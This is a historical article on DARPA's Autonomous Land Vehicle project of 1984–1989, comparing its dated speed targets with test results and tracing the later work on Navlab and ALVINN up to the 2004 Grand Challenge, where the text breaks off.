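# DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle (1984–1989) and missed self-driving dates

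## What DARPA planned in 1983

The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) was an eight-wheeled robot that the aerospace company Martin Marietta built in the mid-1980s for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). It carried a video camera, a laser scanner and onboard computers inside a fourteen-foot fiberglass shell. DARPA wanted it to drive itself, first along roads and then across open country, and set speed targets for dates from 1985 to 1990. The vehicle passed its early demonstrations but never became generally capable, and DARPA cancelled it in 1988. The dated targets make the ALV an early case where a self-driving schedule can be checked against what happened.

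DARPA is the Defense Department agency that funds long-range, risky research, mostly by universities and companies. In *Strategic Computing*, a plan dated October 28, 1983, DARPA proposed to advance microchips, parallel computers and artificial intelligence together. These fields had made progress separately, but a machine that could see, plan or understand speech would need all three. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. The plan became a ten-year, billion-dollar program, according to *Computer technology*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

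The program had three military applications, roughly one per service: a cockpit assistant for Air Force pilots, a system to help run a Navy carrier battle group, and an autonomous vehicle for the Army. These would draw on general research on chips, computers and AI, which DARPA called the technology base. DARPA also expected demanding applications with fixed dates to "pull" the research forward by defining what researchers had to deliver and when.

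### Cooper, Kahn and the case for dates

Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, gave the applications their prominence. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office and had conceived the program, wanted to build the technology first and find uses for it later. According to the Good Science Project, a science-policy nonprofit, Kahn thought research was too uncertain for anyone to name end products in advance. He saw Cooper's approach as a NASA style of management, in which everyone works toward one hard target, whereas his own office had developed broad, flexible tools.

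Cooper accepted that research was uncertain, but he was concerned about Congress. The phrase "technology base" meant little to people outside computing, and without a date they could not tell whether the money was producing results. One history of the program, quoted by the Good Science Project, gives his view as "there has to be a target date."

DARPA also had an engineering reason for including applications, apart from their value in selling the program. It wanted to test the new technology at a realistic scale, because methods that work on laboratory models can behave differently in full-sized systems. Each application therefore had to demand an "aggressive but feasible" level of performance. But judging what was feasible required knowing in advance what the research could deliver, and Kahn's objection was that nobody knew this.

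Kahn eventually relented, and Cooper's version of the program won funding. But the early budget looks more like Kahn's version. DARPA planned to spend $295 million in fiscal years 1984 to 1986, including $159 million on the technology base and $48 million on the applications. Cooper did change the order of work. He wanted the applications to start at about the same time as the research they depended on because, as the Good Science Project explains, waiting several years was not politically realistic. So the vehicle would have to meet annual deadlines using computers and vision programs that did not yet exist.

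### From an underwater vehicle to a land vehicle

Kahn originally proposed an autonomous submarine. It would have tested the sensing and planning software with simple controls, no terrain and few obstacles. But the Navy already had highly classified research on underwater navigation, so Kahn reluctantly agreed to a land vehicle for the Army. In October 1983, DARPA still said an underwater vehicle might "prove preferable".

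The change made the technical problem much harder, because a land vehicle has to find a safe path through clutter, so computer vision became central to the project. Clinton Kelly, the robotics manager whom Cooper had asked to help define the applications, wanted a vehicle that walked on legs. Colleagues persuaded him that legs would multiply the engineering problems for little gain, and he settled for wheels.

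DARPA initiated the vehicle project without a request from the Army, although the Army was interested in autonomous vehicles. In *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (1985), the Army engineers Leighty and Lane described a 1981 study, commissioned by the Army, that suggested a hundred uses for AI and robotics. They wrote that potential users had expressed a need for autonomous vehicles for jobs such as reconnaissance and resupply. The Army's laboratories had meanwhile warned that the technology was immature.

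### The targets and their conditions

DARPA gave the example of a reconnaissance vehicle that could travel up to 50 km across country. It would plan a route from a digital map, revise the route when sensor data did not match the map, and move at speeds up to 60 km/h. The early yearly milestones were more modest. A later history in the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) gives the speeds from the 1983 plan. Leighty and Lane listed the demonstrations as they stood in 1985, with their conditions.

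| Year | 1983 targets, from the National Research Council | Demonstrations listed in 1985 by Leighty and Lane |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | On-road driving at up to 10 km/h | 2 km preset route on a paved road, up to 10 km/h; forward motion only, no obstacle avoidance |
| 1986 | On-road obstacle avoidance begins, with fixed, flat-sided objects about 100 m apart | 5 km road course, up to 20 km/h; fixed obstacles, small compared with the road's width |
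| 1987 | Off-road driving at up to 5 km/h | 5 km of open desert, up to 5 km/h, identifying soil and ground cover |
| 1988 | No figure given | 20 km through a road network, up to 20 km/h, navigating by landmarks and leaving the road to avoid obstacles |
| 1989 | Off-road driving at up to 10 km/h | 20 km of desert with obstacles, up to 10 km/h, replanning when the way is impassable |
| 1990 | On-road driving at up to 80 km/h | 20 km of wooded terrain with isolated obstacles; 50 km of paved and unpaved road, up to 50 km/h |

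The conditions matter as much as the speeds. The plan let the vehicle ignore obstacles in 1985. In 1986 the obstacles would be stationary, simply shaped and 100 m apart, which at 20 km/h leaves about 18 seconds between them. Trees would not appear until 1990. DARPA wanted the finished vision system to detect moving obstacles in the road, but none of the listed demonstrations involved other traffic. A vehicle could have met every target in the table and still been unfit for an ordinary street.

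The two lists also give different top speeds for 1990, 80 km/h in one and 50 km/h in the other. *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985), by Martin Marietta's own engineers, gives a third version. Its 1986 course is 20 km, four times the Army engineers' figure, and its 1987 cross-country route is 10 km, twice their figure. The size of any shortfall therefore depends partly on which list is used, and 80 km/h is the strictest standard for the final year.

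DARPA warned in the plan that specific applications might change, and said its timelines could accommodate new technologies as they appeared. The plan is good evidence of what DARPA publicly promised, but much weaker evidence of what the people behind it privately expected, because it was also written to win funding. It does not record the arguments over the dates.

DARPA's plan tied the vehicle closely to the vision research. The researchers were to handle simple terrain containing crude objects by fiscal year 1986, match landmarks to a map in simple terrain by 1988, and recognize obstacles in complex terrain by 1990. The woodland demonstration that needed this last capability was also due in 1990, which left no time for delays. Reconnaissance in a changing scene was planned for 1992, two years after the final demonstration on the Army engineers' list.

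### Why a camera image is hard to interpret

DARPA defined computer vision as "comprehending a scene from its projected image." This is difficult because a camera projects the world onto a flat grid of numbers. On the ALV, that grid had about 512 by 485 points, each with a value for red, green and blue, or nearly 750,000 numbers per picture. None of them is labeled "road" or "ditch". The grid doesn't record distance, so a small rock nearby and a boulder far away can fill the same patch. Brightness is also ambiguous, because a dark patch may be wet asphalt, a hole, or ordinary ground in shade.

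Early programs dealt with this by looking for edges, places where brightness changes sharply. An edge usually marks the boundary of an object indoors, among painted blocks under even light, but often doesn't outdoors. The National Research Council points out that shadows typically have much stronger edges than roads.

Robots that navigated by camera were very slow even indoors. Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed from 1969, needed about an hour to move a few meters, and most of that time went to vision processing. A decade later, roboticist Hans Moravec's *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance* described a cart that took ten to fifteen minutes to cover each meter because it had to stop, take more pictures and process them. When Moravec tried the same methods outdoors, the cart traveled about 15 meters before its navigation failed, most often because of shadows.

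DARPA's planners had two main reasons to think they could do far better within a few years.

One was the success of expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. The planners hoped to give a vision program stored knowledge too. If the computer held a description of a tree and a rule that trees are obstacles, it could match part of an image to the description and steer around the tree. But the program must first turn the image's raw numbers into something it can compare with the description, which is most of the original problem. DARPA acknowledged that existing programs could recognize objects only in "highly specific task domains". Handling shadows, partly hidden objects and unfamiliar angles would take significant advances.

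The other reason was parallel computing. Scaling up from laboratory experiments, DARPA estimated that vision for a vehicle moving at up to 60 km/h would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second. The most powerful conventional computers of 1983 could execute 30 to 40 million, so the vehicle would need a computer roughly 250 to 3,300 times faster. Conventional single-processor machines were getting faster by 20 to 30 percent a year at most. Even at 30 percent a year, a 250-fold increase would have taken about 21 years. Using many processors at once seemed to be the solution, and it suits the first stages of vision well because the computer performs the same small calculation on every part of the image. Researchers would still have to rewrite their programs for these machines.

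The computers also had to fit on board. DARPA wanted them to occupy no more than 6 to 15 cubic feet, weigh less than 200 to 500 pounds and draw under one kilowatt, including cooling. That meant cutting size, weight and power by a factor of 10 to 10,000. Navigation would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rules per second. Typical systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 per second.

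Moravec's cart offers a rough check on DARPA's estimate of the computing speed needed for vision. According to the National Research Council, the cart needed about ten minutes of computing per meter on a machine that ran one million instructions per second. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers a meter in 0.06 seconds, so it would have to do the same computing ten thousand times faster. That would take 10 billion instructions per second, which is the bottom of DARPA's range.

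So the estimate was reasonable for how fast a computer must be to run methods like the cart's at driving speed. It did not show how much computing would make those methods reliable outdoors, or whether a lack of computing was what made them unreliable. If the methods mistake a shadow for an object, running them on a faster computer produces the same error sooner. Elsewhere in the plan, DARPA gave a much higher figure of a trillion operations per second for the project's long-range vision goals, which has the same limitation.

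### How Kelly set the schedule

Kelly and Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, negotiated the dates with experienced vision researchers, asking them what milestones would be reasonable and when. Kelly found the answers far too conservative. He later said he took the researchers' numbers and added about 20 percent. He wanted ambitious milestones because he thought the pressure of building the vehicle would advance the research.

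The researchers objected strongly, and Kelly made some concessions. He thought the resulting schedule was too easy, while the researchers still thought it was too hard. Ohlander, who was responsible for the research the vehicle needed, considered it much more ambitious than the other two applications.

If Kelly remembered the 20 percent figure correctly, and then retreated from it, the final targets were probably within about a fifth of what the specialists had suggested. Some of the optimism was Kelly's, but most of it would then have been in the specialists' estimates before he changed them. They also had a stake in the plan, since DARPA was a major funder of their field and its new vision program was about to award contracts.

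## The Autonomous Land Vehicle's tests and cancellation

DARPA advertised for a contractor in January 1984 and invited three companies to submit full proposals. It chose Martin Marietta, which had built remotely operated vehicles and had a suitable test site outside Denver. The August 1984 contract was worth $10.6 million over 42 months, with an optional 24-month second phase for another $6 million. The University of Maryland would adapt its working vision program to the vehicle. Hughes and a smaller firm, Advanced Decision Systems, would develop the planning software.

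Most of the vision research intended for the vehicle belonged to SCVision, a separate program in DARPA's computing office, whose contracts came later. Carnegie Mellon received its contract in January 1985, MIT in August 1985 and three late entrants in 1986. Meanwhile, DARPA added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one originally scheduled, perhaps to coincide with congressional budget hearings. The vehicle therefore had to drive before many of the researchers had started, and Martin Marietta built it mostly from off-the-shelf parts.

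The finished machine weighed eight tons and stood ten feet high and nine feet wide. It had a diesel engine and turned like a tank, by stopping the wheels on one side. The shell held racks of computers and an air conditioner, and the team also packed the electronics in dry ice to stop them overheating, according to FlightGlobal (2010). A Vicom image processor handled the pictures, and Intel single-board computers did the navigation. Martin Marietta could get a Vicom immediately and a Maryland researcher knew it well, though it wasn't an especially good machine. For the first demonstration, the only forward-facing sensor was a single color camera.

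### From camera image to steering command

Lowrie and colleagues described how the vehicle followed a road in May 1985. Each cycle had six steps:

1. The camera took a picture. The Vicom combined the red, green and blue values so that pavement stood out from its surroundings, blurred the result to hide the texture of the road surface, and marked every point as road or not road.
2. The vision program traced the border of the road region to find the edges.
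3. It converted the edge points from positions in the picture to positions on the ground, and used them to calculate a center line. For the first 15 to 20 feet it assumed that the road was flat. Farther out, it assumed that the two edges were parallel.
4. The software checked whether the result was reliable. It compared the calculated width of the road with the known width, and the new center line with the previous one.
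5. If the result passed, the navigation program fitted a smooth curve to the center line and divided it into 25-centimeter steps. This was the planned path.
6. Every 40 milliseconds, the control program compared the vehicle's position, heading and speed with the path and corrected the steering and speed.

The reliability check multiplied two scores. Suppose the program calculated a width of 5.4 m for a road that was 6 m wide. The error is 10 percent, so the width score is 90 out of 100. If the new center line was also 0.7 m from the old one, the agreement score would be 0.55. The product is 49.5, just below the cutoff of 50, so the software would discard the picture.

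Producing a center line took about 2.4 seconds, or 60 steering corrections, so the vehicle was always following a path calculated from an old picture. The engineers worked out how old the picture could safely be. The track was about 6 m wide and the vehicle 3 m, and they wanted it to stay within 0.5 m of the center. They estimated the steering error at 0.3 m plus 2 cm for every meter of path, which limited each path to 10 m. The vehicle also had to keep moving while the computer processed the next picture, so two processing periods had to fit within those 10 m:

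speed × 2 × processing time < 10 m

At the target speed of 5 km/h, or 1.4 m per second, the computer had up to 3.6 seconds per picture. The planned 2.4 seconds left some margin.

### The May 1985 run

About 80 military and academic officials watched the demonstration on May 31, 1985, according to Lockheed Martin, Martin Marietta's successor. The vehicle covered 1,016 m in 1,060 seconds, an average of about 3.5 km/h. The rules let it fall back on a stored map of the track for up to 25 percent of the distance when the vision program failed. It drove 870 m, or 86 percent, under visual control. The software overrode the vision program 18 times, mostly for less than a meter, so a few longer stretches probably made up most of the remaining 146 m.

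The run therefore met the vision requirement but was slower than the 5 km/h target. The vision program produced 238 center lines, or one every 4.5 seconds instead of every 2.4. At that rate, the engineers' formula gives a maximum speed of about 4 km/h, so slow processing or rejected pictures may explain why the vehicle missed the target.

DARPA claimed that the vehicle had driven 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle before it. The National Research Council says it was 1,000 times faster. Moravec's cart covered about 6 m per hour indoors, which would make the ALV nearly 600 times faster. But in a footnote, the Council also mentions a Japanese vehicle that followed roads at up to 30 km/h in 1977, almost nine times the ALV's average speed. That vehicle used specialized hardware to track white lines and other features, whereas the ALV picked out the whole road surface by its color. DARPA's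 claim was therefore wrong about autonomous vehicles as a whole, though it is defensible if it covers only robots that had to interpret a general scene.

### From road following to open country

The next demonstration, in November 1985, was harder. The vehicle had to reach 10 km/h on a straight road, take a sharp curve at 3 km/h, stop at a T-intersection, turn around on the spot and drive back, this time without relying on the map. Martin Marietta added a laser range finder that measured the distance to a grid of 256 by 64 points twice a second, out to about 20 m. The engineers found it could locate the road as well as obstacles. The vehicle passed but often behaved erratically, which its engineers blamed on the complexity of the system. By then it was running 25,000 to 30,000 lines of code on ten processors.

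One such problem, in early 1986, involved the camera, which could turn to keep a curving road in view. When one edge of the road disappeared from the picture, the vision program turned the camera toward it, while the navigation program used the same picture to turn the whole vehicle. Neither program allowed for the other's correction, so the camera swung too far and lost the opposite edge. The vehicle veered from side to side until it left the road.

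Martin Marietta spent much of 1986 improving the road-following software. *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues, 1987) reports that the vehicle drove 4.5 km in June 1986 at up to 10 km/h, including a near-hairpin turn. In October it steered around obstacles on the road, and separately reached 20 km/h on a clear stretch. At that speed it could travel up to 18 m between pictures, well beyond the 10 m path in the 1985 calculation.

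Obstacle avoidance was the main new element of the formal demonstration in November 1987, a year after the date in the 1985 lists. The vehicle averaged 14 km/h, against a requirement of 10, and reached its required top speed of 20. It steered around plastic trash cans at up to 8 km/h. The 1986 target had been to drive at up to 20 km/h on a course with obstacles, and the vehicle had now reached that speed and avoided obstacles, but not at the same time.

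In August 1987, a team from Hughes brought its planning and obstacle-avoidance software to Denver. For the first time, an autonomous vehicle drove cross-country on a route it had chosen itself, using a digital map and its sensors. It went around gullies, bushes, rock outcrops and steep slopes. In these and later trials, which continued for about a year, the vehicle reached 3.5 to 5 km/h and completed about 75 percent of its traverses, according to the National Research Council. A person in a pickup truck drove the course at 10 km/h.

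That completion rate applies only to carefully selected ground. The vehicle could reliably detect obstacles only if they were at least 2 to 3 feet high, and the team chose routes without smaller obstacles that could endanger it. Ditches remained a major problem. The laser measured shape but not material, so the software could mistake a bush the vehicle could have pushed through for a solid obstacle. The trials therefore don't show how the vehicle would have performed on the unfamiliar ground a reconnaissance vehicle would have to cross.

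### Shadows, dirt and four road algorithms

Following a road proved much harder than Martin Marietta or DARPA had expected, and results could change from one test to the next. Trees cast shadows across the pavement, and in the fall the low sun glittered off polished pebbles in the road surface. Heavy vehicles working around the ALV tracked dirt onto the road. Harsh weather and the ALV's weight led to frequent repairs, which left patches of fresh asphalt.

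These things caused trouble because of how the software recognized pavement. Turk and colleagues explained that the pavement at the test site was relatively blue and the dirt beside it relatively red, so subtracting the blue value from the red one separated them well. But the program needed a cutoff between road and dirt, and the right one varied with the light and weather. The program set the cutoff by sampling parts of each picture where it predicted the road would be. If those samples contained shadow, dirt or new tarmac, the cutoff was wrong and the program could misplace the edge of the road.

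The first version sampled 125 fixed points, some of which landed on grass or dirt whenever the road curved. The engineers then used each picture to predict where the road would be in the next, and sampled there. They also stopped averaging all the samples and took the median of the 15 highest values, because clean pavement usually scored higher than shadows, potholes and patches, though not dirt. These repairs were sensible, but each depended on facts particular to that road and its surroundings.

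Researchers also tried several methods of calculating the road's shape. The first, Maryland's "vanishing point" algorithm, worked in the laboratory, but on the real road a pothole at the edge could make the calculated road fold back over the vehicle. Its replacement, the "flat-earth" algorithm, ran quickly but was accurate only on level ground. The third, "hill-and-dale", handled slopes but not curves. The fourth, "zero-bank", handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

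Faster computers would have helped with that last problem. The National Research Council puts the computing power available when the program ended in 1989 at about 100 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). In 1983, DARPA had estimated that the vision system would need 10,000 to 100,000 MIPS at 60 km/h, which is 100 to 1,000 times as much. Even if the requirement fell in proportion to speed, a vehicle at 20 km/h would still have needed 33 to 330 times the available computing power.

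The ALV reached 20 km/h because following a familiar road by color takes far less computing than the general vision system DARPA had in mind. A team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich simplified the problem even more. Its vehicle reached 100 km/h on the autobahn by tracking road edges and a few other features, using twelve 10-MIPS processors by 1989. It did not detect obstacles, and shadows or puddles could confuse it. Computing power therefore wasn't the main limit on road speed. It was harder to make the software work when the road looked different, and nobody had a general method for that.

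### Targets against results

The table compares the main targets with what the ALV did. DARPA dropped the remaining milestones in late 1987, so it never formally tested the ALV against the later targets.

| Date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km at 5 km/h, at least 75% under visual control | 1.016 km at about 3.5 km/h, 86% under visual control |
| November 1985 | Up to 10 km/h on a road with a sharp curve, without using the map as a fallback | Passed, with erratic behavior |
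| 1986 | Up to 20 km/h on a road course with fixed obstacles | 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h in June; obstacle avoidance and, separately, 20 km/h on clear road in October |
| 1987 | Cross-country driving at up to 5 km/h | 3.5 to 5 km/h on selected routes, about 75% of traverses completed |
| 1988 | 20 km through a road network at up to 20 km/h, using landmarks | No formal test; 20 km/h reached on a simpler course in 1987 |
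| 1989 | Cross-country driving at up to 10 km/h, with replanning | No formal test; best speed 5 km/h |
| 1990 | On-road driving at up to 80 km/h (50 km/h in the 1985 list) | No formal test; best speed 20 km/h |

The vehicle came close to its early targets, with some slippage in 1986. The largest increases in speed and difficulty were still ahead when development stopped. In 1985, Lowrie and colleagues wrote that the first two demonstrations needed no major breakthroughs but the next two would require overcoming "significant technology voids". Early success was therefore weak evidence that the later dates were realistic.

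### Did the demonstrations crowd out research?

Charles Thorpe, who led road-following research at Carnegie Mellon, warned in 1985 that the program's scientific goals could be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos". His colleague Takeo Kanade helped review the project in November 1987 and praised Martin Marietta's work, but called the program "too much demo-driven". He argued that the company was spending much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques to assemble for a demonstration instead of integrating new research.

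Both men had an interest in the outcome, since Carnegie Mellon had its own DARPA-funded test vehicle, the Navlab. But plenty of evidence supports their complaint. In the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, the ALV team ran more than 400 tests, including 60 over the whole track, which left little time for anyone else's experiments. The emphasis on speed also discouraged work that is best done slowly, such as finding better ways to divide an image into regions. Advanced Decision Systems wrote an obstacle-avoidance program that worked only on roads, so the company couldn't test it in a parking lot.

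Outside researchers had practical difficulties too. Denver was far from most of their laboratories, and Martin Marietta's computers did not originally run Unix, the operating system that academics normally used. The company was not connected to the ARPANET, DARPA's computer network, until at least late 1987, so researchers could not easily send their programs to Denver. Martin Marietta's staff also had little time to convert them.

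The contractors' staff had the same disagreement. In *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, Shapiro (2008) recalled that two of his managers came in while he was writing route-planning software. One wanted it "more AI-like" and the other wanted "a more engineering approach". He wrote that DARPA was having the same argument, and that its outcome pushed the project in the applied direction.

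Historians of Strategic Computing later concluded that the vehicle had not advanced the research as Cooper expected. Once Martin Marietta had a machine that ran on existing technology, the company was wary of replacing working parts with experimental ones and risking a public failure. In the historians' view, the ALV stifled new technology and used money that might have done more good in basic research.

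Defenders of the project can reply that the demonstrations gave vision research its first serious outdoor test. Maryland's vanishing-point algorithm had worked in the laboratory, and its weakness became obvious only on a real road. Cross-country driving also changed how researchers defined an obstacle. As the National Research Council explains, researchers had mostly looked for isolated objects with simple shapes. They now had to ask whether the vehicle could safely cross a piece of ground, which depends on the ground's slope and material and the vehicle's speed.

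At a 25th-anniversary event, Clinton Kelly, who had run the project at DARPA, said that "almost everything around today" had "originated with the ALV program", according to FlightGlobal. He also called it the first use of a laser scanner for autonomous navigation. Kelly was defending his own project, and his first claim is too broad because the Munich team, for example, was developing its road-following methods independently. The National Research Council makes a narrower claim, that the ALV was the first mobile robot to combine a color video camera with a laser scanner of this kind. Shakey had already used a simpler laser range finder indoors.

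New research eventually reached the vehicle. In the summer of 1986, Carnegie Mellon supplied a path planner and an obstacle-detection program. By 1987 Martin Marietta had rebuilt the ALV with computers that could run Unix and with a Warp, a parallel computer developed at Carnegie Mellon under Strategic Computing. It had also reorganized the software so that researchers could replace individual parts more easily. Relations between Martin Marietta and the universities improved as the company's engineers discovered how difficult the problem was.

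The Hughes trials are probably the best evidence for both sides. They showed that a full-sized vehicle was valuable for research, but they were an outside team's experiment, not one of the formal demonstrations. DARPA could have had that benefit with fewer public deadlines, although Cooper might then have found it harder to keep Congress interested.

### The end of the program

The review in which Kanade took part began on November 6, 1987, the day after the successful road demonstration. On the review panel's advice, DARPA abandoned the milestones and ended development of the vehicle. Martin Marietta would keep it running as a national test bed for vision researchers, in a second phase that began in March 1988.

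Few researchers came, and many preferred to collect images from the ALV's sensors and work on them in their own laboratories. This suggests that the demonstration schedule was not the only reason they had stayed away. The first phase had cost more than $13 million. The test bed alone would now cost $3 million to $4 million a year, with another $2 million for related planning, vision and sensor projects.

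DARPA had hoped the Army would use the technology, but the Army showed little interest and had no requirement for robotic combat vehicles. One officer complained that the vehicle was so large, slow and white that it would be an easy target, apparently not realizing that it was a research vehicle. DARPA cancelled the program in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency, and Martin Marietta stopped work that winter.

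## From Navlab and ALVINN to the DARPA Grand Challenges

When Martin Marietta stopped work on the ALV in the winter of 1988, DARPA was already paying for another self-driving vehicle, at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. The university had begun its road-following work in October 1984, two months after Martin Marietta won its contract. The two projects ran side by side for about four years, and Carnegie Mellon's continued after the ALV ended.

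Ronald Ohlander, DARPA's AI manager, had wanted a second vehicle from the start. He expected Martin Marietta to be too busy with demonstrations to try experimental software, and he had little control over the ALV because another DARPA office ran it. He later recalled wanting to "see what a university could do with a lot less money."

Carnegie Mellon started with Terregator, a six-wheeled robot that exchanged data by radio with a computer in the laboratory. By December 1984 it was driving itself in Schenley Park, five months before the ALV's first demonstration. It had problems similar to the ALV's. The black-and-white cameras could barely pick out the edges of gray asphalt, and the software sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads because the trunks had sharper edges. The researchers therefore had to mark the path with masking tape.

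Terregator was too small to carry all the sensors the researchers wanted, and its radio link was too slow for the data. In May 1985, the month of the ALV's first demonstration, Carnegie Mellon proposed converting Chevrolet vans instead. The first two would cost less than $1.2 million, with up to three more for other laboratories at $265,000 each. Budget cuts reduced the plan to one van, the Navlab, which was running by early 1986.

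In early tests the Navlab moved at 10 cm per second, so a program could spend ten seconds processing an image while the van covered one meter. In that time, the ALV at 20 km/h would have covered about 55 m. Navlab researchers could therefore test slow methods on a real path and address speed later. They also rode in the van with its computers and could drive it to a test site before switching to automatic control. Their experiments could fail without embarrassing anyone, whereas DARPA invited the press to watch the ALV.

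Carnegie Mellon also sent software from Pittsburgh to the ALV in Denver. Its path planner and obstacle-detection program arrived in 1986, and by early 1987 it had installed a large library of image-processing functions on the vehicle. DARPA had wanted the university to combine other laboratories' vision software as well, but that mostly failed. Programs designed indoors tended not to work outdoors, and the Navlab team found it easier to write its own.

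### ALVINN's first drive

The Navlab's first road-following programs, like the ALV's, used features and rules that programmers had chosen. Pomerleau (1989) described ALVINN ("Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network"), which learned its own features and rules. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, or weights. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a value. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

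ALVINN had three layers:

- The input layer had 1,217 units. Of these, 960 held a camera picture shrunk to 30 by 32 points, using only the blue value because it gave the best contrast between road and surroundings. Another 256 held distances from a laser range finder. The last recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous picture.
- The hidden layer had 29 units, each connected to every input.
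- The output layer had 46 units, each connected to every hidden unit. Forty-five stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and one passed the light-or-dark result to the next cycle.

That makes about 37,000 connections. The van steered in the direction represented by the steering unit with the highest value. During training, Pomerleau set the target for the correct unit to 1.00 and the targets for its neighbors on each side to 0.89, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10, instead of activating only one unit. A slight shift of the road in the picture then required only a slight change in the outputs, which made the task easier to learn.

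Collecting enough real pictures under different conditions would have been difficult, so Pomerleau wrote a program to draw artificial ones. It had nearly 200 settings, including the road's width and curvature, the size of shadows and the position of the camera. He trained the network on 1,200 of these pictures, using each one 40 times. The training method, back-propagation, calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Training took about half an hour on the Warp, Carnegie Mellon's parallel computer, whereas the university's researchers had spent many months getting similar performance from conventional image processing.

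On new artificial images, the network chose a direction within two units of the correct one about 90 percent of the time. It then drove the Navlab along a 400 m path through a wooded part of the campus in sunny fall weather. Its speed was 1.8 km/h, about half the ALV's average in its first demonstration. Carnegie Mellon's conventional program drove the same path twice as fast, but it ran on the Warp, a faster computer than ALVINN's.

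The drive showed that a network trained entirely on artificial roads could follow one real road. It couldn't handle a fork, where it might favor both branches and swing between them. Pomerleau wrote that he needed more extensive tests before drawing definite conclusions about how the network compared with other methods.

### Learning from a human driver

Artificial pictures soon became a limitation. The computer took about six hours to draw a set, and the network performed poorly at sharp bends if the artificial roads curved less than the real one. Highways and open country would have required a much more complicated drawing program.

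Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described a replacement training method in which a person drove the van while the network received each camera picture and the driver's steering direction. But a competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so the network would never see how to recover after drifting to one side. It could also forget what it had learned about curves during a long straight stretch.

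To deal with drifting, the software made 14 extra pictures from each real one, seven shifted to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 cm, and adjusted the steering direction for each. For example, if the driver was aiming for a point in the middle of the road and a shifted picture made the van appear 1 m too far right, the correct answer for that picture became a left turn toward the same point. The network could therefore learn to recover from mistakes without the driver having to make them.

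To keep the network from losing its ability to steer through curves, the software kept a working set of 200 pictures. Each round added 15 new ones and removed 15 old ones, mostly those the network already handled best. After about 50 rounds, or five minutes of driving at 4 mph, the network could steer by itself, including on stretches it had not seen. By then Pomerleau had reduced the network to five hidden units and about 5,000 connections. It processed 25 pictures per second and drove at the van's maximum speed of 20 mph, more than twice as fast as any other vision program had driven the Navlab.

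Separate ALVINN networks learned to drive on a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. Each drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or the network reached a difficult intersection. ALVINN chose only a steering direction and couldn't yet plan a route or decide which way to turn at an intersection.

The networks could also learn to rely on the wrong features. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau described training one on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, because it had been steering mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left. The ALV's color rules had also depended on facts about one road, but Martin Marietta's engineers had chosen those facts themselves. Pomerleau had to examine the network's weights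 to find out what it relied on.

By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had outgrown the van, so it built Navlab II from an Army Humvee. Navlab II also used neural networks. It reached 88 km/h on ordinary roads and 28 km/h on rugged ground, according to *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018). Its road speed exceeded the 80 km/h that DARPA had wanted from the ALV in 1990. But that speed came from following roads well. Recognizing landmarks and replanning in woodland, which were among the hardest parts of the ALV plan, were separate problems.

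### Who paid for ALVINN

Pomerleau thanked Strategic Computing for its support through a contract titled "Road Following", although historians of the program have written that it discounted neural networks. He also thanked the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation, and later named DARPA as the Navlab's main funder.

These accounts are compatible. Strategic Computing paid for the van, the Warp and a team with a broad assignment to follow roads, and one member of that team tried a method the program's planners had not favored. This supports Robert Kahn's case for funding general research more than Robert Cooper's case for fixed targets. ALVINN came too late to help the ALV. Pomerleau presented it at a conference in Denver in November 1988, seven months after DARPA cancelled the ALV project.

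### Across the United States in 1995

In July 1995, Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, a doctoral student, traveled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in Navlab 5, a modified Pontiac minivan. The van steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015).

The steering program was RALPH, not ALVINN. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*, RALPH found the road in video images and chose the direction, while the researchers worked the throttle and brake. The 98 percent figure therefore covers only steering, and people still had to stop for anything in the way. At 60 mph, the remaining 50 miles would be 50 minutes of human steering.

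Pomerleau doesn't seem to have thought the problem was nearly solved. In an interview 20 years later, published by the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2015), he recalled that the team had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years, or between 2005 and 2015. At the time of the interview, he thought commercial vehicles were probably still five or ten years away.

### The desert races of 2004 and 2005

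DARPA returned to autonomous driving by offering prizes. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2001, Congress set a goal that one-third of operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. DARPA (2006) cited this goal to support its decision to hold a race. The act asked for "unmanned remotely controlled technology", which a vehicle with a distant human driver could satisfy. DARPA made the task harder by prohibiting remote driving.

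The first Grand Challenge offered $1 million to the fastest vehicle to finish a 142-mile desert course within ten hours. Teams could not drive the route beforehand, and the course would have no moving obstacles. Overbot's *Rules*, a competing team's copy of a 2003 draft, shows that vehicles did not have to obey traffic signs or signals.

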